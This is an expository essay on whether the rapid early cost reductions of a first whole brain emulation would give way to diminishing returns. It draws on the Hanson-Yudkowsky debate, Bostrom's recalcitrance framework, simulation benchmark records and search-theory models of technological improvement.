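# Diminishing returns after early gains in brain emulation: whether fast improvement of a new technology lasts

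## The claim that early gains would run out

A whole brain emulation, or em, is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson (2012) wrote that building one would require scans of a brain at fine spatial and chemical resolution, models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a lot of fast, parallel computing. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* follows progress on five species, from a worm with about 300 neurons to the human with about 86 billion, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

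The first working brain emulation (em) would probably waste computing power, so its builders could at first cut its running cost quickly. Researchers have disagreed since 2008 about how long those cuts could continue. The answer affects how cheap ems would become, how soon they would compete with human workers, and how much warning people would have.

Hanson set out his view in a blog post, "Emulations Go Foom", on 22 November 2008. The post was part of an online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether machine intelligence could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments. Hanson starts with investors' incentives. An emulation that costs more to run than any human wage is of little direct use, while exclusive rights to one that undercuts most wages would be worth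 many trillions of dollars. Once an attempt with a one per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, he expects dozens of groups to try. In his scenario, most fail within a decade, but eventually one produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative.

That project will have made the emulation as detailed as its budget allowed, because its first aim was to have something that worked. Reducing the cost becomes the main task only afterwards. The staff try many shortcuts, checking that the emulation stays sane. Hanson expected "several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains to be found easily at first" (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), but thought they would soon become hard to find. A few key insights would bring large savings, but most of the savings would come from many small improvements. In the comments, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make software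 they did not understand so much more efficient. Hanson answered that he was measuring the gains against a first emulation that was likely to be excessively detailed.

Hanson had also stressed small improvements a week earlier, when he wrote about Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to keep using its computer tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. This is a single case, and because the team ran out of money, it is poor evidence of how far the work would have got with more. A project cutting the cost of an em might also depend less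 on outside users, since it could measure the saving from each shortcut on its own machines.

### Cost, speed and copies

An em can become cheaper, faster or more numerous, and it is easy to slide from one to another. Take a project with 1,000 processors, all of them busy running one em that thinks exactly as fast as a living person. Its real-time factor, meaning computer time divided by simulated time, is 1. The programmers then find shortcuts that cut the computing behind each second of thought to a tenth. This is an efficiency gain, and the project can spend it in several ways:

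- run the same em at the same speed on 100 processors and free the other 900;
- run ten copies, each at the speed of life;
- run one em ten times as fast, a tenfold speedup, with a real-time factor of 0.1.

A rival that finds no shortcuts but buys 9,000 more processors can also run ten copies or one fast em, without becoming any more efficient.

The example trades speed for copies at an even rate because it assumes, as Hanson did in his 2012 talk, that cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, up to perhaps ten million times the human pace. He relied on the same assumption when he said that projects would start selling ems once the cost fell well below "speedup-adjusted" wages, which for an em that thinks ten times as fast as a lawyer means the salaries of ten lawyers. But his prediction that the gains would run out is about efficiency. A project could keep adding copies by buying hardware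 long after its programmers had stopped finding good shortcuts.

### Harder, slower, finished

Diminishing returns mean that each further unit of effort yields a smaller proportional improvement than the last. This does not imply that progress slows from year to year, as people often assume. Suppose that halving the em's computing cost takes 100 researcher-years the first time, and that each later halving takes twice as much work as the one before. The number of years each halving takes still depends on how many researchers work on it.

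| Halving of cost | Researcher-years needed | Years with a constant staff of 100 | Years if the staff doubles after each halving | Years if the staff quadruples after each halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3rd | 400 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4th | 800 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 |

With a constant staff, the four halvings take fifteen years and the yearly gain shrinks throughout. If the staff doubles after each halving, a halving arrives every year, and an observer with only the yearly cost figures would see no slowdown. If the staff quadruples instead, the whole sequence takes less than two years and progress accelerates, even though the research gets harder on the same schedule in every column.

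A floor is a different kind of obstacle, a cost or time that no improvement within a given approach can go below. Suppose the em's design needs at least a twentieth of the original computing. Four halvings reduce the computing to a sixteenth, but a fifth would reduce it to a thirty-second, which is impossible no matter how many people work on it, unless somebody changes the approach, for instance by replacing a detailed model of each neuron with a simpler one that has a lower floor.

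"Slowing down" may mean less gain per unit of effort, less gain per year, or arrival at a floor. Measurements of performance over time do not distinguish between these. A plateau is a stretch in which measured performance barely improves, for any reason. The constant staff in the table would seem to be on one for much of its eight-year fourth halving. A project at its floor would be on one permanently, and so would a project that had lost its funding, as Engelbart's did. The term "S-curve", for a path that starts slowly, rises fast and then levels off, also describes a shape without identifying its cause. Hanson's wording, that gains would get hard to find, concerns effort. A forecast of yearly progress also needs a claim about how much effort people, or ems, would supply.

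Hanson had already described two sources of diminishing returns in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. Innovators use up the easy ideas, and in anything made of many parts, equal improvements to one part bring ever smaller gains to the whole. His example is the personal computer, whose power for the money had doubled every couple of years while people using it for documents and spreadsheets noticed only small improvements. The example fits emulation badly, because the cost per calculation kept falling even as the added benefit to those users shrank, and the cost of computing is close to what builders of emulations are trying to reduce. The exhaustion of easy ideas applies better to emulation, though Hanson also noted that a larger economy counteracts it by letting its members explore more innovations.

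### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, arrived at much the same expectation with a vocabulary of his own. He writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort people or machines apply to the system, weighted for quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by applying effort. In the table above, the staff corresponds to optimization power and the researcher-years per halving to recalcitrance, and dividing the first by the second gives halvings per year. Bostrom regards his equation as only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure its terms. It still supports his point that a fast rise is possible while recalcitrance is constant or even moderately increasing, provided the effort grows fast enough.

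He also says that progress does not always get harder, because some improvements make others easier to find. His example is a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the end is quick again because few places are left to try.

He expects recalcitrance for emulations to fall sharply and then perhaps to rise. Creating the first emulation means scanning a brain and interpreting the images, which might require an industrial plant with hundreds of scanning machines. Once it works, programmers could enhance it by changing algorithms and data structures, which is "essentially a software problem" and possibly a much easier one. They could optimize the code, look for simpler models that keep the essential function of single neurons or small networks, and add neurons to some area of the cortex to see what happens. The project could also scan more people, with different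 or better skills, and its managers could learn to organize workers whom they can copy, reset and run at various speeds.

This list is broader than Hanson's. Faster code and simpler neuron models reduce the computing an em needs, whereas extra neurons and more talented volunteers make an em more capable. Gains of one kind could run out while gains of the other continued.

Bostrom expects easy savings in computing if scanning, or the translation of scans into a model, is the last obstacle to fall and computing power is already fairly abundant, because developers would then have had little reason to economize. A project held up to the end by a shortage of computers would have looked hard for shortcuts before its first success, and would have fewer left to find afterward. In the online discussion of Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 6*, one commenter makes a similar point about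 machine intelligence in general, arguing that a project would probably exploit every easy source of improvement on its way to human level. Another wonders whether the problems before the first em merely look larger because researchers know them better and have already broken them into parts. Grace herself thought that the argument for a fast transition in Bostrom's chapter does not hold. There could still be easy savings after the first em, but they depend on the order in which the technologies arrive.

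After that, in Bostrom's account, improvement becomes harder again. Programmers will have removed the worst inefficiencies and tested the most promising variations, and managers will have made the easiest organizational improvements. New scans will add little to the library, since a project can copy one em many times and train each copy in a different field. A single brain might even be enough. Politics could make progress harder, by limiting copying and experiments, or easier, if competition causes those limits to collapse. Bostrom gives no figures, and he concedes that it is unclear how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level emulation.

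### Harder research in a faster economy

Although he thought improvements would be scarce, Hanson expected in the 2008 post that the economy would settle into a new, faster growth rate once ems dominated it, as he thought it had after the arrival of humans, farming and industry. People would again make the easy improvements first. His experience in AI research led him to expect the remaining problems to be very hard, though he allowed that such a wealthy society might solve them. Within a few years, the economy might enter a still faster mode of growth or reach ultimate limits.

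Hanson's figures come from the IEEE Spectrum article. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, and that the farming population doubled about every 900 years. World output now doubles in about fifteen years. Growth thus sped up roughly 250-fold and then 60-fold, and he supposes that another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Dividing fifteen years by those ratios actually gives between three weeks and three months. His later book, *The Age of Em*, also suggests doubling times of less than a month. Two past jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third, and the estimate of the older jump relies on guesses about prehistoric populations.

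Hanson's mechanism does not rely on the jumps. Factories can turn out machine workers far faster than families can raise human ones. The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so a workforce made of computers gets cheaper at that faster rate. A growing economy also brings more money and more users to computing, which speeds up the improvement of computers. Hanson points out that none of this requires the machines to become more intelligent. It also doesn't require programmers to keep finding shortcuts in the emulation software. But two of the three reasons depend on hardware continuing to get cheaper, so the question of diminishing returns now applies to chips rather than ems.

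Hanson's expectation about the em rests on several steps, any of which could fail. The first working version has to contain slack, meaning computing used on detail that the em's behaviour does not need. Its builders have to use up that slack rather than stop early for lack of money, and no new approach can open up many more easy savings. These steps would make further research harder, but progress would slow only if feedback did not make up the difference. The em is unusual in this respect because an em that needs less computing allows more researchers to run on the same hardware. Carl Shulman replied to Hanson on the day of the post that a project with enough computers could turn this feedback into an explosion, in which the growth rate keeps rising because the improved system does more of the improving.

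## How much cheaper a first emulation could be made

The builders of a first emulation would have to choose what to copy without knowing which parts of the biology matter. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats this as a central unresolved question. Neuroscientists cannot yet say how much a faithful copy depends on gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between cells), particular proteins, non-neuronal cells, or neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond). Most projects would rather include too much than too little, because an unnecessary detail only adds to the computing bill, while omitting a necessary one makes the emulation fail, perhaps with no clue as to which omission was to blame.

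Builders might also succeed in emulating a brain without ever learning why a piece of cortex is organized as it is. In the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that builders need a database of low-level facts about a brain and the local rules by which its state changes, and they could have both without that understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom compare this to software that imitates an old computer. The software reproduces the bits in memory and the processor's operations on them but ignores the electronics, because a model of every circuit would run slowly and add little of interest. Programmers can safely ignore the electronics because engineers designed the computer to work that way, but nobody has that assurance about a brain.

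The Roadmap therefore estimates the processing for several levels of detail, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), the usual measure of numerical computing speed.

| What the model represents | FLOPS for one human brain in real time |
|---|---|
| Average activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons exchanging spikes (brief electrical pulses) | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology: currents and voltages along each neuron's branches | 10²² |
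| Chemical concentrations, proteins and finer molecular detail | 10²⁵ and above |

A project that started with electrophysiology and later learned that spiking neurons were enough could cut its computing 10,000-fold. The same discovery would cut computing ten million-fold or more for a project that started at the molecular level. But if electrophysiology turned out to be necessary, a project already working at that level could not reduce its computing this way. Hanson's "several orders of magnitude" is about the size of one step up the table, so his prediction is plausible if the builders start at least one level lower than necessary.

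### Five ways to save

Take a first emulation of middling detail. It divides each of 86 billion neurons into five compartments, which are stretches of membrane with a voltage of their own. It describes each of 170 trillion synapses by three quantities that rise and fall with recent use. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Suppose each synapse costs 8 operations per step, or 80,000 a second, and each neuron 3.45 million a second:

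- synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS
- neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS, and synapses account for 98 per cent of it.

This starting point is close to an estimate by Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report. His *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) puts a human-scale simulation at about 10¹⁹ FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. He assumes the simplest possible neurons, but the choice of neuron model makes little difference where synapses account for most of the cost. The number of synapses is less certain. Schons describes 600 synapses per neuron as five to ten times too few, which implies 3,000 to 6,000, while the example has about 2,000. His figures would make the starting cost one and a half to three times as high.

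Voltage varies along a neuron's branches, so detailed models divide them into compartments. Programmers could simplify a model by merging compartments until the neuron's behaviour changed. Going from five compartments per neuron to one would cut the computation for the neurons to roughly a fifth, but in the example this saves less than 2 per cent of the total. If the builders had started with a thousand compartments per neuron, the neurons would have needed over four times as much computation as the synapses, and merging would have been well worth the effort.

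Updating synapses only when spikes arrive saves far more computation. Cortical neurons fire a few times a second on average, so on nearly all of the 10,000 steps no spike reaches a given synapse, and the program only calculates a small, predictable decay. An exact formula gives the result of that decay over any interval, so the program can wait for a spike and then update the synapse once, for about 100 operations. At one spike a second, that is 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The program must still update the neurons at every step, and they account for most of the 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS that remain, so an 800-fold saving on synapses reduces the computation for the whole emulation by a factor of about 44.

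Real machines would lose some of this saving, because each spike requires fetching data on synapses scattered across memory, and many of the messages must travel between chips. If neurons fired five times a second and these delays multiplied the computing power needed for each update by 7.5, the total would be close to 10¹⁸ FLOPS.

Programmers could also use shorter numbers, since many chips handle 16-bit numbers about twice as fast as 32-bit ones. The lost precision is riskiest where small differences matter. A rounding error can decide whether a neuron near its threshold fires, and a slow change in a synapse can vanish if each increment is rounded away.

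That last problem concerns learning, which the example has so far left out. An emulation with frozen synapses could talk for a while but could not form lasting memories. Adding rules for long-term learning might roughly double the computation, which would cancel the gain from shorter numbers. On these assumptions, the emulation would need the equivalent of 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOPS, or 14 to 47 times less than at the start.

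The two remaining savings are more speculative. Synapses vary greatly in strength, and the builders could delete the weakest, perhaps half of them or more. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work, with its learning intact, after this. Builders could also train an artificial neural network to reproduce the responses of a neuron or a whole region, and use it in place of the detailed model. A network that copied a few seconds of behaviour might be fairly easy to train. But the project might have to run the expensive detailed model for months to produce the data for training a network to copy how a person's beliefs and memories change over that time.

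After large replacements of this kind, the project may no longer have an emulation. The 2025 report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but when a user asks about a childhood memory the diary does not mention, it will probably invent one. A network trained only on an em's outward behaviour could fail in the same way.

### Savings that overlap

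These factors can't all be multiplied together, because each kind of waste can be removed only once and several of the changes remove the same waste. The table shows how much three changes save at the start, and how much they save once the program updates synapses only when spikes arrive. It assumes one spike a second and a threefold overhead on each update, so updating only when spikes arrive itself saves a factor of 40.

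| Change | Factor saved at the start | Factor saved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One compartment per neuron instead of five | 1.02 | 3.2 |
| Deleting half the synapses | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | 2 | 2 |

Deleting synapses and skipping idle updates both cut the computation spent on inactive synapses, so together they reduce computation by a factor of 43, not 80. Merging compartments saves little while synapses take up most of the computation, but it becomes the best remaining option once they don't. A project's list of easy savings can therefore grow for a time as well as shrink. However, merging compartments works only once, and a project that began with five per neuron already has most of the savings it can offer.

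The number of operations is also a poor guide to the size of the machine. For mammalian brains, according to the 2025 report, the main hardware bottlenecks are now memory capacity and the connections between chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used graphics processor, performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second and holds 80 gigabytes. After the savings, the arithmetic in the example would need between 4,500 and 15,000 of these chips. But storing the synapses at 16 bytes each takes 2.7 petabytes, the memory of 34,000 chips. At that point, reducing the arithmetic further would not make the machine smaller, but deleting half the synapses would nearly halve its size, even though it would save hardly any arithmetic.

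Skipping idle updates does reduce how often memory must be read. The original program would have had to read every synapse 10,000 times a second, which would have taken some nine million chips at about 3 terabytes a second per chip. Fast local storage would reduce this number, but skipping idle updates still probably helps more than one would estimate from the count of operations.

A 14- to 47-fold reduction in computation is less than Hanson's several orders of magnitude because the example starts from a lower requirement. If the same project had started at the Roadmap's 10²² FLOPS and reached the same end, the reduction would have been 10,000- to 33,000-fold, mostly from dropping biological detail before using any of the example's programming tricks. Hanson's figure therefore depends much more on how little the first builders know about the brain than on how skilled their programmers are.

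### Cutting without understanding

Yudkowsky's doubts about improving software that nobody understands concerned savings of this larger kind. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he also argued that any technology that could improve the software a thousandfold without driving the emulated people insane would be powerful enough to upgrade them. He concluded that there would be little or no time when ems were cheap but no smarter than the people they came from.

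Hanson replied that he was measuring from a first emulation with far more detail than it needed, and that he thought the Roadmap agreed with him. If the detail does nothing, removing it requires no theory of the mind. In his account, staff try a shortcut, check whether the em is still sane, and keep the shortcut if it is.

Hanson is clearly right about some savings. A programmer who skips idle synapses has to understand the equations but nothing about thought. For other savings, much depends on how good the check is. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers judge simulations of a well-known model of a small piece of cortex by statistics such as how often neurons fire and how closely their firing is correlated. Replacing all the individual synaptic strengths with the average for each population left the correlation measures unchanged. Another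 team saved a great deal of memory by regenerating the connections from random numbers as needed. Both shortcuts are excellent for that model. In an em, however, the individual strengths and connections would hold what the person had learned, and a test of this kind would not detect their loss.

The same model offers some support for Yudkowsky's view. Theorists can calculate the basic statistics of its population activity with equations that don't represent individual neurons. This moves from the second row of the Roadmap's table to the first, and it was made possible by understanding the network rather than by trying shortcuts. It works only for quantities the theory covers. Trial and error could plausibly remove detail that makes no difference, but replacing detail that does matter with something that takes less computation probably requires the kind of knowledge Yudkowsky had in mind.

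Some shortcuts would damage the mind being tested, and he also complained that an economist should at least mention it when a company's plan involves torture and murder. Hanson did not think it was obviously unethical to experiment on a willing em, or on oneself. A project that ran fewer such tests would find fewer savings, or find them later.

### Which technology arrives last

Bostrom argues that the order of inventions determines the slack, and a model by Sandberg, who co-wrote the Roadmap, estimates which invention is likely to come last. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) assumes that an emulation becomes possible once a project can afford enough computing, a scanner can capture a whole brain, and neuroscientists can turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg drew dates for these three advances at random 100,000 times. The necessary level of detail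 varied around electrophysiology, the consensus at the 2007 workshop, and the computing budget varied between a million and a billion dollars. Half of the successful runs produced an emulation before 2064. Computing arrived last in 56 per cent of them, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

Sandberg then calculated how many emulations a million dollars would pay to run on the day the first became possible. He calls this the overshoot, and regards one emulation per million dollars as roughly the point where emulations can compete with people. When computing was the last requirement to be met, the overshoot was between 0.001 and 1, since the project began as soon as it could pay for a single emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, computers had kept getting cheaper in the meantime. The most typical overshoots in those runs were below 1,000, but a quarter reached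 several billion or more and a tenth reached 10¹⁶. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extremes.

Every emulation in the model runs at exactly the level of detail it requires, so the overshoot measures spare computing power, not wasted detail. It still limits how much unneeded detail a project could include. With an overshoot of 1,000, builders could spend a million dollars on a model a thousand times too detailed and it would still run at the speed of a living brain. If computing power were the last requirement to be met, they could barely afford the minimum detail and would have to find out what that minimum was before they could succeed.

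This fits poorly with Hanson's scenario, in which the first em is both too expensive to sell and full of easy savings. If computing is scarce, the first em will be expensive but contain little waste. If computing is abundant, the em could be wasteful and might still cost less than a worker. Hanson's scenario would occur only if a rich project spent everything it had on detail because it couldn't tell which details it could leave out. That could happen, since the biology is uncertain, but it is only one of several possible orders of events.

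Sandberg's percentages deserve little weight. He describes the model as mostly a combination of his own guesses. When he used a different set of historical computer prices, the share of runs in which computing power was the last requirement to be met fell from 56 to 32 per cent.

### The record of simulation speed

No emulation exists yet to improve, so the closest we have to a measurement is how fast people have managed to run one fixed model of brain tissue. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published the best-known such model in 2014, and it is the one whose synaptic strengths researchers later averaged. It represents the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Each neuron has a single compartment that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. At first, one second of the model's activity took several minutes to compute. The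 model became a standard test for makers of brain-inspired computers, and Senk and colleagues collected the results.

The table gives a selection by year of publication. NEST is a general simulation program with versions for ordinary processors and for GPUs. GeNN is another program for GPUs. SpiNNaker is a special-purpose machine made of many low-power processors. FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

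| Year | System | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | NEST, 12 computers | 2.47 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | GeNN, one V100 GPU | 1.84 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | GeNN, one Titan RTX GPU | 0.70 | not given |
| 2022 | NEST, 2 computers | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000 (FPGAs) | 0.25 | 0.28 |
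| 2023 | GeNN, one RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 |

The fastest run of 2023 was 37 times as fast as the fastest run of 2018, an average of about one doubling a year. It was 400 times as fast as the slowest run of 2018, so the measured improvement depends heavily on the starting point. Energy efficiency improved less than speed, with energy use per synaptic event falling about tenfold between the most efficient runs of the two years. Some of the extra speed came from spreading the model over more hardware.

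SpiNNaker is the clearest example of a gain from software. Its designers built it for time steps of one millisecond, but the cortical model needs steps a tenth as long, and the first team to run the model had to slow the machine down 20-fold. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, reached real time with the same kind of chip. They divided the processing of spikes among more cores and synchronized the cores better. They also changed the model's starting conditions to prevent a burst of firing in the first step that the machine could not process in time. They used twice as many boards, so the 20-fold gain in speed was tenfold per board. The energy per synaptic event fell about sevenfold. This took about a year, and nobody needed to understand what the piece of cortex computes. It fits Hanson's picture of large early gains from a clumsy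 first version.

Two sets of GPU tests separate the gains from hardware and software. In *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices*, Golosio, Villamar and colleagues (2023) ran the same version of GeNN on several chips. Simulating ten seconds of the model took 6.48 seconds on a V100 and 2.72 seconds on the newer RTX 4090, a 2.4-fold gain from hardware. On the V100 alone, GeNN needed 1.84 seconds per simulated second in 2018 and 0.65 in 2023, a 2.8-fold gain from software. Together, these gains make the simulation nearly seven times faster. Part of the software gain is an artefact, because the 2018 test, unlike the 2023 test, recorded every spike and used less favourable starting conditions.

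Other comparisons show how rough these figures are. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2020), in *Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs*, measured 2.16 for GeNN on a V100, which was slower than in 2018. In the 2023 tests, the A100 was slower at one version of the task than the V100, the data-centre chip it succeeded. For ordinary processors, nobody has separated the effect of better chips from that of better software. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, ran the model faster than real time on a conventional computer, but both the chips and NEST had changed since 2018. Senk and colleagues say that how much each contributed is unclear, partly because old versions of the program are hard to run on new machines.

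The two FPGA systems used chips of the same manufacturing generation, yet neuroAIx ran five times faster than the IBM machine with about a tenth as many chips. Its engineers had reduced memory delays and added long-distance links between chips. The gain came from these design changes rather than from faster chips or better software, which shows that a new approach can restart progress after an old one slows.

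The speed record has not changed since 2023. Al Hafiz and Podobas (2026), in *NeuroRing*, reached a real-time factor of 0.83 with two FPGAs, and the fastest full-size run they list is still the one at 0.05. They also cite a single-FPGA system that runs at 0.79 and uses 21 nanojoules per synaptic event, less than half as much as neuroAIx. Simulating one second takes that system 0.79 chip-seconds, compared with 1.75 for the 35 chips that ran at 0.05. The chips are different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that efficiency kept improving while the speed record stayed the same. These later teams wanted a compact, flexible machine rather than the fastest one.

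The series is too short to show diminishing returns. The best real-time factor fell from 1.84 to 1.0 in a year and then only to 0.70 in the next two, so an observer in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that progress was slowing. In the following two years it fell 14-fold. The pause since 2023 may also be temporary. There are only a handful of records, each new one tends to come from a different type of machine, and nobody has published how many people worked on them. Without knowing how much effort went in, we can't tell whether each improvement was harder to find than the last. Senk and colleagues expect conventional chips to have difficulty reaching 0.1 without much better algorithms, but think 0.01 is plausible for specialized chips.

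Physics certainly allows further gains in efficiency. BrainScaleS, a system with analogue circuits for neurons, runs a reduced version of the model 10,000 times faster than real time and uses at most 12 nanojoules per synaptic event, which Senk and colleagues put at five to six orders of magnitude more than a brain needs. The benchmark also leaves out the savings that matter most to Hanson's argument, which would come from finding that some biological detail is unnecessary, because its model is fixed and was fairly simple to begin with. The model also does not learn, and adding learning would make it slower.

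Larger simulations remain far from real time. In 2024, as Schons recounts, researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 GPUs to simulate 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of brain time, running at 1/120 of real-time speed. They gave each neuron 600 synapses on average and guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which was far too coarse to show individual cells. They were testing computing at human scale, not trying to reproduce anyone's mind.

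Running a simulation at larger scale can also reduce how much work each GPU does. The Fudan run simulated about 50 trillion synapses at 1/120 of real time, or some 30 million synapse-seconds per GPU each second. A single RTX 4090 running the small cortical model manages about 1.1 billion, roughly 36 times as many. The chips and models differ, but according to Schons, the large run was slow mainly because its GPUs spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

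## Why each further improvement is harder to find

The simulation records don't show whether each gain took more work than the last, but simple math gives a reason to expect it. Suppose programmers look for a cheaper em by trying designs at random and keeping the cheapest so far, and that a design's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The costs of the first n designs are then n random points on a line of length 1. These points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, which by symmetry all have the same average length. The cost of the cheapest design is the length of the first piece, so its expected value is 1/(n + 1).

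Ten trials bring the cost down to about 0.09, a hundred to about 0.01 and a thousand to about 0.001. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many trials.

On average, a late success cuts the cost by the same proportion as an early one, but late successes are rarer. If the best cost so far is c, a new design that beats it will cost c/2 on average. The chance that a new design beats it is c, so when the cost halves, the chance of another success halves too. In a thousand trials the programmers should expect only seven or eight successes, about three of them in the first ten trials.

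Successes become rarer at this pace whatever the distribution of costs. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) proves that after K independent draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw beats the best so far is about 1/K, apart from some random variation. Similarly, if the climate is not changing, the chance that today is the hottest of the last K days is 1/K. The distribution affects only how much each success lowers the cost. Suppose the share of designs that cost less than some small amount c is proportional to c^γ. The uniform case has γ = 1, and a larger γ makes very cheap designs scarcer.

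| γ | Trials needed for a further tenfold gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 1,000 times as many |

In every row, the best cost falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/γ). This is a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

Under some distributions, better designs become rare faster than under any power law. Jones considers one in which each equal increase in productivity (for an em, seconds of thought per unit of computing) cuts the share of better designs by the same factor. The best productivity then grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. A project that has made 100 trials needs about 10,000 in total to double its productivity and 100 million to double it again. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes an argument of this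 form that self-improving AI would fizzle out, but he rejects the argument.

So far the cost could fall towards zero. Suppose instead that the costs of designs are uniformly distributed between 0.05, the floor in the earlier example, and 1.

| Trials | Expected best cost without a floor | Expected best cost with a floor of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.136 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.059 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.051 |
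| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0501 |

The part of the cost above the floor still falls about tenfold at each step, but it soon makes up very little of the total, so the last 9,000 trials save less than 2 per cent. A steady power law has turned into a plateau. The project could hardly have predicted this after ten trials, because luck alone often changes the best of ten by more than the two columns differ.

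People may also stop looking for improvements before they reach the limit of what is possible. Fioretti, who studies learning in organizations, retells the case of a ship's crew whose navigational equipment broke down as they entered a harbour. By trial and error they found faster and faster ways of doing the calculations by hand, until one was fast enough for their needs. A graph of their times would show a plateau even if the calculations could have been done faster.

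### Parts that depend on each other

Economists first used this reasoning to explain why the cost of making a product often falls as a power of the number already made. In Muth (1986), *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, people on the shop floor try techniques at random from a fixed population of possibilities. This also explains three ways in which real costs depart from a smooth power law: they fall slowly at first, fall irregularly and eventually stop falling. The formula above shows the slow start, since going from one trial to two lowers the expected cost by only a third, whereas going from 100 to 200 halves it.

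Muth treated the whole process as a single part. *The Production Recipes Approach to Modeling Technological Innovation* (Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues, 2000) instead models it as a recipe, a complete description of the engineering process in which changing one step also changes the cost of others. With suitable settings, the paper's simulations of learning on the shop floor matched observed cost curves. This is only modest support for the model, because the match depends on the choice of settings.

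McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, simplified the recipe model enough to solve it. In their version, a technology consists of parts, each with its own cost. Each attempt at improvement draws new costs for a randomly chosen part and the d − 1 others that depend on it. The new costs replace the old ones only if their total is lower.

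When the parts are independent, d is 1. If ten such parts each cost 0.1 at first and are improved in turn, the expected total cost falls from 1 to 0.1 after nine attempts on each part (90 in all), and to 0.01 after 99 attempts on each. Having more parts makes the search longer, but another tenfold reduction still takes about ten times as many attempts.

If four parts are linked, changing any one of them gives all four new random costs, each between 0 and 1. An attempt succeeds only if the new costs add up to less than the current total. As that total falls, all four costs have to be low at the same time. The table shows the average number of attempts needed for the next success.

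| Present average cost of a part | Attempts per success, independent part | Attempts per success, four linked parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 940 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 15,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.4 million |

Linked parts are no harder to improve than independent ones at the start, so a project would get little warning of the later slowdown. Once costs are low, each success also saves less, cutting the total cost of four linked parts by a fifth on average, compared with half for an independent part.

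McNerney and colleagues find that after many attempts, cost falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(γd), where d is the number of linked parts and γ measures how hard each part is to improve on its own. With γ = 1 and four linked parts, cutting the cost tenfold takes 10,000 times as many attempts. Manufacturers commonly report that unit costs fall by a fifth with each doubling of cumulative output, which would correspond to a γd of about 3. The slope depends only on the product of γ and d, so we can't tell from the curve whether the parts are closely linked or just hard to improve individually.

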